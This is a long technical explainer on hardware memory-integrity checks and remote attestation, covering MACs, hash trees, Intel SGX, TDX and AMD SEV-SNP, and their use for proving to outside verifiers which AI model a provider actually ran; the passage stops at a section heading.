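# Hardware memory-integrity checks as a way to attest AI computation

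## How a processor checks its memory and reports to an outsider

In remote attestation, a computing device produces signed evidence about its own hardware and software so that a party elsewhere can decide whether to rely on it. In memory integrity checking, a processor tests whether the bytes it reads from its memory chips are the bytes it stored, and it does this on every read. Engineers developed these techniques for uses such as online banking, copy protection and cloud computing. AI governance researchers have since taken them up as a way for an AI developer to prove to a regulator, a customer or a foreign government what its machines computed.

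Suppose a company claims that a particular audited model produced the answers its service gave last month. The company is the prover, the party that makes the claim and controls the machine. The verifier is an outside party, here in another country, who wants evidence about that machine but does not control it. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) starts from nearly this case, with an operator that has a regulatory duty to run a particular model version. The operator can hand over logs with valid signatures, but if someone has swapped the model or disabled a safety filter, the software will keep signing well-formed logs that no longer match what ran.

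Testing the service from outside is not enough either. *Are You Getting What You Pay For* (2025) examined ways to catch a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper language model. A provider can make the statistical tests less effective by substituting on a random share of requests, and can evade the other tests if it recognises their prompts. The paper found no software method that works reliably against a determined provider. It rated trusted execution environments (TEEs) as the most robust option. TEEs use hardware to isolate code and data, and are designed to stop the machine's operator from reading or changing them.

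Doubt about which model answers a request is already a practical problem. *AEX* (2026) cites an audit that found 17 unofficial "shadow" model services in 187 papers. But customers mostly cannot ask for hardware evidence yet. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock offers TEE-protected inference to the customers who call its models.

### The path of one memory read

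A large model's weights and working data do not fit inside a processor, so they are stored in separate memory chips. On AI accelerators, these are usually stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor. The memory path is the route data takes between the compute units and those chips.

To read from memory, a compute unit requests the data at some address. The request goes first to the cache, a small, fast memory on the processor chip that holds copies of recently used data. If the cache has no copy, the memory controller, also on the processor chip, sends the address over a bus to the memory chip. The memory chip returns a block, typically 64 bytes, which travels through the controller into the cache and on to the compute unit.

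Elbaz and Champagne (2008), in *An Overview of Cryptographic Techniques for Memory Authentication*, draw the trust boundary at the edge of the processor chip, with the bus and the memory outside it. *Hardware Mechanisms for Memory Authentication* (2009), a longer survey by Elbaz, Champagne and colleagues, describes an attacker who connects a second, malicious memory to the bus, along with a switch that selects which memory answers each read. That is a fair model of a company that keeps the machine in its own building. The survey also assumes that the chip resists every physical attack, which is a large assumption when the prover can keep the chip for years.

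The memory controller is the obvious place for a check, because every block from outside the chip passes through it and the check runs only once per fetch. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer from the company Confidential.ai, says AMD chose to encrypt there for the same reason, since encrypting on every cache hit would be unacceptably slow.

A check at the memory controller misses faults that arise closer to the processor core. *Electromagnetic fault injection against a System-on-Chip, toward new micro-architectural fault models* (2019) reports faults in a second-level cache that shifted data relative to their addresses. It proposes sending a tag along with the data, which the processor checks either at every cache level or just before it uses the data. Two proposals for AI chips instead add an independent checker farther out, on the chip's data path or beneath its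 memory.

### Altered, moved and stale data

Elbaz and colleagues define memory authentication as the ability to verify that the data a processor reads at an address is the data it last wrote there. Stored data can fail that test in three ways:

- Someone replaces a block with a value of their own choosing, so the data is altered. The literature's name for this is spoofing.
- Someone answers a read at one address with the genuine block from another address, so the data has moved. This is splicing.
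- Someone records a block and later puts it back at the same address, after the processor has written a newer value there. The data is then stale, and the attack is a replay.

The standard defence is a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that the processor computes from the data with a secret key. The key stays on the chip, so nobody outside can compute a valid tag for a block they invented, and the tags can be stored in untrusted memory next to the data. The kinds of tampering a tag detects depend on the inputs used to compute it. Suppose the processor writes 7 to address 40 and later overwrites it with 9, while address 41 holds 3.

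If the processor computes each tag from the data alone, the tag for the 9 at address 40 is `MAC(K, 9)`, where `K` is the key. If an attacker changes the 9 to an 8, the processor recomputes the tag from the 8, finds a mismatch and stops. A blind guess at a 64-bit tag would succeed about once in 2^64 attempts. But the attacker can copy the 3 and its tag from address 41 to address 40. The processor then recomputes `MAC(K, 3)`, finds a match and accepts the wrong value.

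With the address in the tag, the copied block carries `MAC(K, 3, 41)`, but the processor asked for address 40 and computes `MAC(K, 3, 40)`, so the check fails. A replay still works. The attacker keeps the old value 7 and its tag `MAC(K, 7, 40)`, then puts both back. *SecDDR* (2022) explains that the attacker must restore the data and its MAC together, at the same address, for the old pair to pass the check.

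To detect an old value, the processor includes a version number in the tag, a counter that goes up each time it rewrites the block. The old tag was `MAC(K, 7, 40, 1)`, but the current version is 2, so the processor computes `MAC(K, 7, 40, 2)` and finds that the tags don't match. This check provides freshness, the guarantee that a read returns the latest value written and not an older valid one.

The scheme works only if the processor has a trustworthy record that the current version is 2. If the version numbers are stored in outside memory, *MGX* (2020) points out, an attacker can roll back the data, the MAC and the version number together. Keeping them on the chip is safe but takes a lot of space. Elbaz and colleagues put the storage for a 64-bit number per 512-bit block at 12.5% of the protected memory, or 128 MB on the chip for 1 GB outside. Keeping a hash of every block on the chip would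 catch all three faults without a secret key, but would take 25% of the protected memory. At 12.5%, an accelerator with 80 GB of HBM would need 10 GB on the processor, where caches hold tens or hundreds of megabytes.

Only one input to the MAC, the counter, needs protection against replay. *Streamlining Integrity Tree Updates for Secure Persistent Non-Volatile Memory* (2020) describes designs that therefore protect only the counters, using a hash tree whose root stays on the chip.

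Data that never changes after loading needs even less. No older version of it exists, so the address alone is enough, as Elbaz and colleagues note. Model weights during inference come close to this case, unless the machine loads a second model at the same addresses under the same key. The first model's blocks are then stale data with valid tags.

### Encryption and error-correcting codes

Many processors already encrypt their memory, but an attacker who cannot read the data can still change it to their advantage. If the attacker modifies the ciphertext, the processor decrypts it to a different value and carries on without detecting the change. In counter mode, where the processor combines the data with a key-dependent stream of bits, flipping one bit of the ciphertext flips exactly that bit of the data. In other modes, a modified block decrypts to garbage. The attacker cannot choose the garbage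 but, as Asad and colleagues observe, garbage in a critical data structure can crash a program or steer it into exploitable behaviour. Elbaz and colleagues recount an attack on a cryptoprocessor in which an adversary corrupted encrypted code to make the machine reveal confidential information.

AMD mixes the address into the encryption, so a block moved to a different address also decrypts to garbage. This does not prevent replay, because an old ciphertext restored to its original address decrypts correctly to the old value.

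Server memory also carries error-correcting codes, commonly 8 check bits for every 64 bits of data, which let the controller repair any single flipped bit and notice any two. These codes are good at catching accidents. The formula for the check bits is public and involves no secret, however, so anyone able to write the data can write matching check bits. The attacker does not even need to know what the data is. The usual codes are linear: if `C(d)` stands for the check bits of data `d`, and ⊕ for flipping bits, then

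`C(d ⊕ Δ) = C(d) ⊕ C(Δ)`

To flip a chosen pattern of bits Δ, the attacker also flips `C(Δ)` in the check bits, which produces a valid codeword. The attacker can compute this combination in moments, though stray radiation is very unlikely to produce it. An old block also passes the check if the attacker restores it along with its old check bits. Some designs store a MAC in part of the space for check bits.

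### The attestation report

So far the only party with any assurance is the processor. The verifier abroad does not have the MAC key and cannot check a single tag, and the company could type up a record of successful memory checks by hand. An attestation report, a statement about a device's state signed with a key inside the device, is the means of carrying evidence outward. Asad and colleagues describe AMD's version in enough detail to follow:

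1. During manufacture, AMD fuses a secret into each chip. The chip derives its signing key from that secret and from its firmware version, and AMD issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When software loads, a separate security processor on the chip computes a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of what it loads. It works page by page. Each new hash covers the previous hash, the hash of the page's contents, the page's address, its type and its permissions. One changed byte gives a different final value, and so does loading the same pages in another order.
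3. The verifier sends a random challenge.
4. The security processor puts the measurement, the firmware version and the challenge into a report of about one kilobyte and signs it.
5. The verifier follows the certificates back to AMD's root key, of which it should hold its own copy, and looks for revoked certificates. It checks the signature and the challenge. It also checks that debugging was off and that the firmware is recent enough. Last, it compares the measurement with a reference value, the hash it expected to see.

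Intel's SGX works in much the same way. An SGX program first obtains a report with a MAC, which can be verified only on that machine. A special component therefore verifies the MAC and replaces it with a signature that outsiders can check (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022, *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments*).

Such a report shows the verifier that a genuine chip of a certain type signed it. It does not record memory reads, and a chip with weak memory checks can produce an equally valid signature, so the verifier relies on the manufacturer for how well that type of chip protects its memory. The manufacturer vouches for this in what *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's attestation architecture by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, calls an endorsement, a signed statement that devices of a given kind have certain capabilities.

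Someone also has to produce a trusted reference value. *They don't care about this* (2026) notes that this requires auditing and compiling the source code, which takes more time and skill than most users have. Asad and colleagues add that the build must be reproducible to the byte, since a single embedded timestamp changes the hash. For AI models, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a TEE hash the weights and inference code when evaluators test the model, and again at deployment. Matching hashes would show that the deployed model is the one that was tested. The paper describes this method as close to production-ready, one to four years away as of 2025.

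The challenge proves that the device signed after the verifier asked, but Birkholz and colleagues warn that the device may have collected the values long before it signed them. *Attestable Audit* (2026) notes that load-time measurements cover only the initial state of a TEE. If every read between loading and signing passed the memory check, nobody changed the measured bytes from outside the chip during that time. The check does not detect changes made by software inside the TEE, because whatever that software writes gets a valid tag, even after an attacker has taken it over.

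### Data checks and function checks

A MAC over data, address and version shows only that the bytes at an address are the ones the processor last wrote there. This checks the data, but the verifier in the opening case wants to check the function, that is, whether this output follows from these inputs and this model. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a framework for auditing language-model providers, states this requirement as `Srv(x) = M(x)` for every input `x`, where `Srv` is what the server returns and `M` is the model the provider claims to run.

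Memory checks can pass even when the computation is wrong. For example, a weight of 3 and an input of 4 should multiply to 12. The memory check confirms that 3 and 4 came back intact. If the compute unit then produces 13, through a fault or because it ran other code, the processor writes 13 to memory with a valid tag, and every later read of it passes. One of the frauds that *IMMACULATE* considers is a provider that advertises 16-bit arithmetic but runs the model in a cheaper 8-bit format. Such a provider could keep the advertised weights in memory, where every block would pass the check, and round them on the way to the multipliers.

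*VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary attestation certifies which software is installed but guarantees nothing about what the device computes afterwards. It builds on a stronger protocol, proof of execution. The verifier sends a challenge and names a function, optionally with an input. Trusted hardware and firmware on the device monitor the run and abort it if anyone interferes. They sign a token only after the function has run to completion. The token ties together the challenge, the function's code, its entry point, the input and the output. On a microcontroller board, this added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%, to the running time. The design is for small edge devices and does not cover physical attacks.

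*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) gets a similar effect on server hardware by placing a hash of the input and the response in the signed attestation document, next to the measurement of the program. *PAL*M* (2026) does something comparable for operations on generative models, including chat sessions. When a job uses a graphics processor, it adds a separate attestation token from that processor.

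To conclude from such a document that "this output came from this model", a reader needs three premises: someone has read the measured program and knows that it computes what the company says, the hardware executes instructions correctly, and nobody changed the program or its data between loading and signing. The third premise is about memory. If an attacker can replace a block of memory with a stale copy during the run without being detected, the device will sign a valid report that ties the wrong output to the right program.

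## Hash trees in secure processors

A hash tree, or Merkle tree (after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle), lets a processor detect stale data anywhere in its off-chip memory while keeping only a few bytes on the chip. The chip doesn't have nearly enough space to store a version number or hash for every block, so the tree keeps those values in off-chip memory and protects them with further hashes.

To build the tree, the processor hashes every block of data. It packs the hashes of several neighbouring blocks into a node, which is also a block in outside memory, and then hashes the node. It packs the node hashes into nodes one level up, and repeats this until a single node remains. The root is the hash of that top node, and it stays in a register on the chip, where an attacker who controls the memory cannot reach it.

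### Reading and writing through the tree

A checked read goes like this:

1. The processor fetches the block and computes its hash.
2. It fetches the node that holds the stored hash of that block and compares the two.
3. The node also came from outside memory, so it could be a forgery. The processor hashes the node and compares the result with the hash in the node above.
4. It repeats this up to the top node, whose hash it compares with the root on the chip.

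If any comparison fails, the processor stops. A write changes the block's hash, so every node above the block has to change too:

1. The processor checks the existing path up to the root, as for a read.
2. It writes the new block and puts the new hash into the node above.
3. It hashes that changed node, puts the result into the next node up, and continues until it has replaced the root.

The scheme fails without the check before the write, because each node also holds the hashes of the block's neighbours. *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors* (Gueron, 2016) describes the attack this would allow on a closely related tree. Just before the write, the attacker restores an old version of a neighbour, along with its old entry in the node. The processor then computes a fresh, valid path over the altered node, and the old version passes every later check.

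In the earlier example, address 40 first held 7 and now holds 9. Writing the 9 changed every hash on the path from that address up to the root. An attacker who replays the 7 must also restore the old version of each node between it and the root. The restored data is all genuine and consistent with itself, but the tree detects the replay because the hash of the old top node doesn't match the new root. To avoid detection, the attacker would have to find different contents with the same hash, which a cryptographic hash function is designed to make infeasible.

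Without this protection, a replay attack can expose private data. In *Caches and Merkle Trees for Efficient Memory Authentication*, Gassend, Suh and colleagues (2002) describe such an attack on XOM, a secure processor design from 2000 whose tags covered data and address but could not detect old values replayed within the same run. Suppose a protected program outputs a buffer one item at a time and keeps its loop counter in external memory. The attacker records the counter and restores the old value after every pass, so the loop never reaches its limit. It runs past the end of the buffer and outputs whatever private data comes next. Gassend, Suh and colleagues consider this exact code somewhat unlikely, but expect complex programs to contain similar weaknesses.

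### The cost for 16 GiB of memory

Take 16 GiB of memory, which is 2^34 bytes, in blocks of 64 bytes. That makes 2^28 blocks, or about 268 million. If each hash is 8 bytes long, a 64-byte node holds eight of them, and each level has one-eighth as many nodes as the level below:

`2^28 blocks → 2^25 → 2^22 → 2^19 → 2^16 → 2^13 → 2^10 → 2^7 → 2^4 → 2 → 1`

There are ten levels of nodes above the data. Their total size, as a share of the data, is

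`1/8 + 1/64 + 1/512 + … ≈ 1/7`

or about 2.3 GiB. In general, with `m` hashes per node, the extra storage is `1/(m − 1)` of the data and the number of levels is about `log_m(N)` for `N` blocks.

The hash tree's storage overhead is tolerable, but its memory traffic is much worse. An ordinary processor reads 64 bytes to get one block. A processor that uses the tree, with no tree nodes in its cache, reads the block and ten nodes, 704 bytes in all, or eleven times as much. To write a block, the processor has to fetch the same path, update it and send it back to memory.

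Eight bytes is also short for a hash. With an unkeyed 64-bit hash, an attacker could find two blocks with the same hash after roughly 2^32 tries, which an ordinary computer can do quickly. Designs with entries this short therefore use MACs, which need the processor's secret key. Longer hashes make the tree deeper because fewer fit in each node. With 16-byte hashes, a node holds only four, so the same memory needs fourteen levels and extra storage equal to one-third of its size.

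### Keeping tree nodes in the cache

The main result from Gassend and colleagues at MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science concerns where to put the checking hardware. If it sits between the processor's second-level cache and memory, data in the cache needs no check, but every cache miss requires checking the whole path to the root through slow outside memory. If it sits between the first and second-level caches, many tree nodes come from the fast second-level cache, but even a read of data already in that cache requires checking the whole path.

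Their solution was to store tree nodes in the second-level cache alongside the program's data, and to trust everything in that cache. On a miss, the processor climbs the tree only until it reaches a node that is already cached. The processor checked that node when it entered the cache, and nobody outside the chip can have altered it since, so it can serve as the root of a smaller tree. Writes also require less hashing, because a changed block stays in the cache and the processor computes its new hash only when the block is evicted.

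This works because programs tend to use nearby addresses together. In the 16 GiB example, one node on the third level covers 512 blocks, or 32 KiB of data. Once the processor has fetched that node, it can use the node for every check within those 32 KiB.

Gassend and colleagues measured the effect with SimpleScalar, a software model of a processor. They simulated a 1 GHz chip that executes up to four instructions per cycle, with a second-level cache of between 256 KB and 4 MB and a 1.6 GB/s memory bus. With 4 GB of memory and 16-byte hashes, the tree had thirteen levels. They ran nine programs from SPEC2000, a standard set of processor benchmarks that includes a compiler, a file compressor and several scientific simulations. For each program they skipped the first 1.5 billion instructions and measured the next 100 million.

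Without tree nodes in the cache, two of the scientific programs, swim and applu, ran about ten times slower than on an unprotected processor, and a larger cache did not help. With nodes in the cache, the overhead was under 25% for most programs. It peaked at just under 50% for mcf with the smallest cache, and stayed under 20% for all nine programs with a 4 MB cache. Caching the nodes also cut the extra memory reads per cache miss from thirteen to less than one on average for every program.

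The remaining overhead had two causes. Tree nodes took up cache space, so some programs had more cache misses on their own data. The extra reads also slowed programs that already used most of the memory bus's bandwidth. For these programs, the hashing hardware could become the bottleneck, cutting performance by up to half when it processed data at half the speed of the bus. Hashing fast enough to keep up with memory is much harder on an AI accelerator, whose memory delivers terabytes per second.

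Computing a hash took 80 cycles in the simulation, and the processor began working on the data while the check ran in the background. This is usually safe, because a failed check voids the whole run. The exception, which is important for attestation, is a signature. An attacker could alter some data just before the program signs a result, and the signature might leave the chip before the check finished. Signing instructions therefore have to wait until every earlier check has passed.

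### Checking later with a log

If a processor only signs a result at the end of a run, it only has to detect whether any read went wrong, not identify which one. *Hardware Mechanisms for Memory Integrity Checking*, by Suh, Clarke and colleagues in the same MIT group, uses this to avoid the tree walk. Their processor logs everything it writes to memory and everything it reads back, and compares the two logs later.

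The full logs would be enormous, so the chip stores only a short fingerprint of each. The fingerprint is an incremental multiset hash. A multiset is an unordered collection in which the same item can occur more than once, and "incremental" means that the processor can add an item without going back over the earlier ones. In the version that Suh and colleagues used, the processor hashes each new entry with a secret key and combines the result with the fingerprint by exclusive-or, a bitwise operation that gives the same total in any order. The chip also has a clock that counts upwards. The procedure has three parts:

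- When a block leaves the cache, the processor advances the clock and stores the new time next to the block in memory. It adds the address, value and time to the write fingerprint.
- When a block comes back, the processor adds the address, value and time that the memory returned to the read fingerprint. It raises an alarm if that time is later than its own clock.
- To check, it reads back every block that is not already in the cache, and compares the two fingerprints.

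Honest memory returns each written entry exactly once, so the fingerprints match. Now suppose the block at address 40 leaves the cache with the value 7 at time 1, comes back, and leaves again with the value 9 at time 2. The attacker answers the next read with the old 7 and its old time. The two logs are then:

`written: (40, 7, 1), (40, 9, 2)`

`read: (40, 7, 1), (40, 7, 1)`

Even if the attacker returns the 9 later, the processor has still read the first entry twice and written it once, and this mismatch remains until the check finds it.

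In simulations much like the earlier ones, this scheme usually slowed programs by less than 5% while they ran, and by 15% at worst. The tree with cached nodes typically slowed them by 20–30%, and by as much as 50%. The log also used less memory, adding 6.25% for the stored times where the tree added 33%, but it needed two to three times as much hashing hardware.

Those timings leave out the check itself, which has to read all the memory the program uses. The log is therefore faster only if checks are rare. Suh and colleagues put the break-even point at roughly 100,000 to a million memory accesses between checks, with the lower figures for programs that use little memory. The check adds negligible time to a program that runs for a minute and signs one result at the end. Suh and colleagues also designed a version that arranges many small logs in a shallow tree, so that a check reads only the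 regions the program has touched since the last one. This version slowed programs by 5–10% in general and 20% at worst while they ran, and made frequent checks practical.

The drawback is that a program can work on forged data for a long time before anyone notices. If it sends out secrets in the meantime, a later alarm can't undo the leak. This matters less to a verifier who cares only about a signed answer, because the check only has to come before the signature. An accelerator with 80 GB of memory that delivers 3 TB per second could read all of it in about 27 milliseconds. That delay would slow a chatbot considerably if it were added to every word, but it would matter little for a signature once a minute.

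### A tree over the counters only

The MIT tree protects every block of data against every kind of tampering, but a MAC is enough for any block whose version number is trustworthy. In *Using Address Independent Seed Encryption and Bonsai Merkle Trees*, Rogers, Chhabra and colleagues therefore gave each data block its own MAC and built the tree over the version numbers alone. They called this a Bonsai Merkle Tree.

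Counter-mode encryption needs a counter for each block so that it never uses the same stream of bits twice. The processor increases the counter each time it writes the block to memory, so the counter can also serve as the block's version number with almost no extra overhead.

An attacker who restores an old block and its old MAC must also restore the old counter, and the tree over the counters detects that.

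Counters are small, so a tree over them is much smaller than a tree over the data. Rogers and colleagues pack the counters for a 4 KB page into one 64-byte block, which holds 64 counters of 7 bits each and a 64-bit identifier for the page. When a counter runs out, the processor gives the page a new identifier and re-encrypts it. In the 16 GiB example, the counters take 256 MiB, and a tree over them with eight hashes per node takes about 37 MiB, compared with 2.3 GiB for the tree over the data. The MACs still take 2 GiB if each is 8 bytes long, but no tree covers them, so the processor reads only the one it needs.

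Rogers and colleagues tested the Bonsai tree on a simulated 2 GHz processor with 21 SPEC2000 programs. With encryption in both cases, the average overhead fell from 12.1% with a standard tree to 1.8% with the Bonsai tree. Encryption alone accounted for 1.6%, so the Bonsai tree added only about 0.2 percentage points on average. For the programs that used memory most heavily, the overhead fell from more than 60% in the worst case to less than 15%. Most of the improvement came from freeing cache space. Nodes of the standard tree filled 32% of the second-level cache on average, compared with 2% for the Bonsai tree.

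The gap in slowdown between the standard tree and the Bonsai tree grew with the length of the MAC. With 256-bit MACs, the standard tree slowed programs by 53.2% and the Bonsai tree by 2.4%. The Bonsai design also reduced extra storage from 33.5% of memory to 21.5%, but more than half of that saving came from using shorter encryption counters than the design it was compared with. Nearly all the remaining extra storage holds MACs.

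These results are from a simulation in which the processor let instructions proceed while a check was still running. A design that waits for each check would be slower.

### Intel's memory encryption engine

Intel put a counter tree into a mass-market product with the first version of SGX, introduced in its Skylake processors. SGX runs a program inside an enclave, a TEE that even the operating system is not supposed to read or change. The memory encryption engine, a unit attached to the memory controller, protects the enclave's data outside the chip. *Memory encryption for general-purpose processors*, a journal article about the engine, calls it the first protection of this kind in a widely deployed general-purpose processor.

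Each node in this tree stores eight 56-bit counters, one for each block below it, and its own 56-bit MAC. The trees described above store hashes of the lower nodes instead. The processor computes the MAC from the node's counters, its address and the matching counter one level up. The counters and MAC take 504 bits in total, so they fit in one 64-byte block. When the engine writes a block of data, it increases the matching counter at each level and recomputes the MACs. If an attacker restores an old node, its MAC no longer matches the newer counter above it. The top-level counters stay on the chip.

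The engine protects one region of memory, whose size the machine fixes when it starts. The default was 128 MB. Gueron's conference slides, *Intel® Software Guard Extensions (Intel® SGX) Memory Encryption Engine (MEE)* (2016), give the size of each part:

| Contents | Size | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted program data | 96 MB | outside memory |
| Version numbers and MACs for the data | 24 MB | outside memory |
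| Counters, first level | 1.5 MB | outside memory |
| Counters, second level | 192 KB | outside memory |
| Counters, third level | 24 KB | outside memory |
| Counters, top level | 3 KB | on the chip |

When its cache is empty, the engine needs six reads from outside memory to deliver one block: the data, its MAC, its version number and three levels of counters. The cache is a small one inside the engine that holds version numbers and counters, and the engine stops climbing the tree when it finds one there. At best, it needs two reads, for the data and its MAC.

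Intel was stricter than the MIT group about failed checks. No data enters the processor's cache until it has passed every comparison. At the first mismatch, the engine drops the data and locks the memory controller, which hangs the machine. The engine generates new keys after a restart, so an attacker gets one guess per restart, with a 1 in 2^56 chance of forging a MAC. Gueron estimates that a forgery would take about two million years on one machine, even at one restart per millisecond.

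Gueron measured the slowdown with a single benchmark, a program that plays the board game Go, on ten input files. The program ran between 2.2% and 14% slower in an enclave, averaging 5.5%, though the slides give the top of the range as about 12%. To isolate the engine's effect from SGX's other overheads, he chose a program that fitted entirely into protected memory and rarely entered or left the enclave. Programs that do not fit slow down more, because SGX has to move pages between protected and ordinary memory.

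Large AI models far exceed the 96 MB limit. A language model with 7 billion one-byte weights is about seventy times that size. Intel's design allowed a region of up to 256 MB, which is still far too small for such a model. To extend the same four levels to 16 GiB of data, the chip would need about half a megabyte for the top counters. Each added level would cut that to an eighth, but would add a memory read whenever the needed counters aren't in the cache.

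### From checked memory to a signed result

Attestation was a goal of the MIT papers from the start. In their example, Alice rents time on Bob's computer and wants to know that Bob ran her program and did not invent the answer. The processor contains a private key, and its manufacturer publishes the matching public key. Alice sends her program, and the processor runs it without outside interference and signs a certificate containing the result and a hash of the program.

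The processor's signature is enough if the computation fits on the chip. If it needs outside memory, Bob can tamper with the memory bus, for instance by making the program finish early with a wrong answer, and the processor will sign that answer. If the processor also checks memory, Alice learns from a valid certificate that a genuine processor ran her program and that the outside memory behaved correctly throughout, so she has the right result if the program has no bugs.

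She needs both the memory checks and the signing key. Without the key, Bob could run the program in a simulator and change whatever he liked, since the output would look the same. The memory checks would then be useful only for finding accidental faults, and Gassend and colleagues note that ordinary error-detecting codes do that with much less overhead.

The MIT work led to AEGIS, a single-chip secure processor that Suh, Devadas and others designed and built. It draws its secret from physical random functions, which turn tiny manufacturing differences between chips into a value unique to each chip. The University of Connecticut lecture slides *Memory Integrity Checking in AEGIS and Intel SGX* (2017) present the two designs together as applications of memory integrity checking.

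SGX's attestation covers less than Alice's certificate. According to Gueron, an enclave can prove that it runs on a genuine processor under SGX's restrictions, and that the measurement it reports is trustworthy. The program itself must attach its results to the attestation, because the hardware does not sign them automatically. Even this narrower attestation depends on freshness. Without it, an attacker could load a forged enclave, record its memory, load the legitimate enclave, and replay the recorded code into it. The forged program would then run while the processor reported the legitimate program's measurement.

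Alice's certificate is close to ideal for a regulator who wants to know which model produced an answer. But the tree cannot authenticate data that a disk or network card writes directly into memory, because that data did not come from the processor. Gassend and colleagues set aside an unprotected area for such transfers and leave the program to authenticate the data before using it. A model's weights would arrive this way, so the certificate would identify the model only if the measured program hashed the weights and either compared the hash with a known value or included it in its signed output. The scheme also assumes that Bob cannot open the chip and read its key.

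### Attempts to lower the cost

Taassori (2020), in *Low Overhead Secure Systems*, designed a hash tree called VAULT for a full 16 GB of memory. Blocks share parts of their counters, and the number of children per node varies by level, which makes the tree smaller and easier to cache. Because the tree covers all of memory, programs no longer have to swap pages in and out of a small protected region. Taassori reports that VAULT has less than a third of SGX's bandwidth overhead.

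The strongest recent claim comes from disk storage, where *Efficient Storage Integrity in Adversarial Settings* (2025) reports integrity protection at near-zero overhead. It also describes earlier work that used trees with 128 children per node, so that each check passes through far fewer levels. That low overhead may not carry over to a processor's memory path, because disks are much slower than memory and leave more time to compute hashes without noticeable delay.

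Overhead is still an objection to using hash trees in AI chips. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026) calls the overhead of both standard and Bonsai trees "nontrivial", because the accelerator has to fetch MACs and several levels of nodes from outside memory. Some accelerator designs avoid the tree by computing version numbers from the order of the neural network's operations. Intel dropped the tree in its later server processors, and AMD's encrypted server memory never had one. Both companies' designs protect far more memory than the original SGX but do not check that the data is fresh.

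## Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP: encrypted memory without a freshness check

Cloud providers usually rent out servers as virtual machines. Each virtual machine has its own operating system, and a control program called the hypervisor shares the hardware among them. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP) turn a whole virtual machine into a TEE. They encrypt its memory and are meant to stop the hypervisor from reading or changing it.

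Neither TDX nor SEV-SNP keeps a version number for each block of memory, so both accept stale data from anyone with access to the memory bus. This matters to a verifier because the attestation report depends on data in the same memory.

### How TDX checks a read

Intel's technical paper *Architecture Memory Protections for Confidential Computing* (2026) describes TDX's two modes. In both, an engine between the caches and the memory bus encrypts every block with AES-XTS, a standard method that mixes the block's address into the encryption. The hypervisor cannot use the keys that protect the virtual machines. Trusted Intel firmware called the TDX module manages those machines instead.

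The default mode, logical integrity, adds one ownership bit to each 64-byte block. The processor sets the bit to 1 when it writes the block with a protected key, and to 0 when it writes the block with any other key. Suppose a virtual machine has stored 9 at address 40:

- If the hypervisor reads address 40 with its own key, the processor finds a 1 and returns a fixed pattern. The hypervisor does not get the 9, or even its encrypted form.
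- If the hypervisor writes to address 40, the processor allows the write but clears the bit. When the virtual machine next reads the address, the processor returns the fixed pattern and flags the data as poisoned.

This prevents software replay without using version numbers. The hypervisor cannot record the encrypted 7 that address 40 held earlier, and anything it writes there clears the bit. Intel therefore claims protection against software replay in both modes.

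The ownership bit does not help against an attacker with access to the memory hardware. Logical integrity has no MAC, so an altered or moved block decrypts to garbage without triggering an error, and a stale block written back to its original address decrypts correctly.

The second mode, cryptographic integrity, adds a MAC to each block. The processor computes the MAC from the encrypted data, a value derived from the address, and the ownership bit. This is roughly `MAC(K, 7, 40)` from the earlier example, which does not detect a replay. Intel's table of protections lists "No" for physical replay in both modes. For physical attacks on integrity, it lists "No" for the logical mode and "Partial" for the cryptographic mode.

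The MAC is also short. Intel's paper gives its length as 28 bits in one place and 29 in another, compared with 56 bits in the original SGX engine. At 28 bits, a blind guess would succeed about once in 268 million tries. According to Intel's notice on encrypted memory frameworks, the cryptographic mode is available on 5th-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 processors with performance cores.

### AMD's ownership table

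SEV-SNP records the owner of each 4 KB page of memory in the Reverse Map Table, which AMD's white paper *Strengthening VM Isolation with Integrity Protection and More* (2020) describes. The owner can be the hypervisor, a particular virtual machine, or AMD's security processor. If a virtual machine owns the page, the table entry also records the address that machine should use to access it.

The processor consults the table when it translates a program's address into a physical one. It checks every write, and every access by a protected virtual machine to its own private pages. It does not check reads by the hypervisor, which would get only encrypted bytes. The processor then caches the result, so it does not consult the table again for every block it fetches.

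Ownership alone would not stop the hypervisor from swapping one page for another behind the virtual machine's back. AMD handles this with a second step, called page validation:

1. The hypervisor assigns a physical page to the virtual machine at a certain address. The processor marks the new table entry as not validated.
2. The virtual machine validates the page with an instruction that only it can use for its own memory. It must never validate the same address twice.
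3. If the hypervisor later substitutes a different physical page, that page's entry is still not validated. The virtual machine gets an exception when it touches the page, and can shut itself down.

The second step relies partly on software inside the virtual machine, because an operating system that carelessly validated an address a second time would lose the protection.

AMD's stated aim is to guarantee that a virtual machine reading a private page always sees the value it last wrote, or gets an exception. This is very close to the definition of freshness. But the processor enforces it only by blocking other software from writing to the page. It never checks the data itself, so the guarantee fails if someone changes the memory without going through the processor.

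When the hypervisor moves a page out to disk, AMD's security processor computes an authentication tag for the page and stores it in memory that the hypervisor cannot write. When the page returns, the security processor checks that its contents and address are unchanged. Pages that stay in memory have no such tag.

The table below shows how these designs handle the three kinds of tampering. The first two rows cover an attacker who controls the hypervisor, and the other rows cover an attacker with access to the memory hardware.

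| Attacker and design | Altered data | Moved data | Stale data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, TDX in either mode | Next read fails | Next read fails | Next read fails |
| Software, SEV-SNP | Processor blocks the write | Processor blocks the write or raises an exception | Processor blocks the write |
| Physical, TDX logical mode | Decrypts to garbage, no alarm | Decrypts to garbage, no alarm | Accepted as current |
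| Physical, TDX cryptographic mode | MAC check fails | MAC check fails | Accepted as current |
| Physical, SEV-SNP | Decrypts to garbage, no alarm | Decrypts to garbage, no alarm | Accepted as current |

These are the results the designs should give when the hardware and firmware work as intended.

### Why Intel gave up the tree

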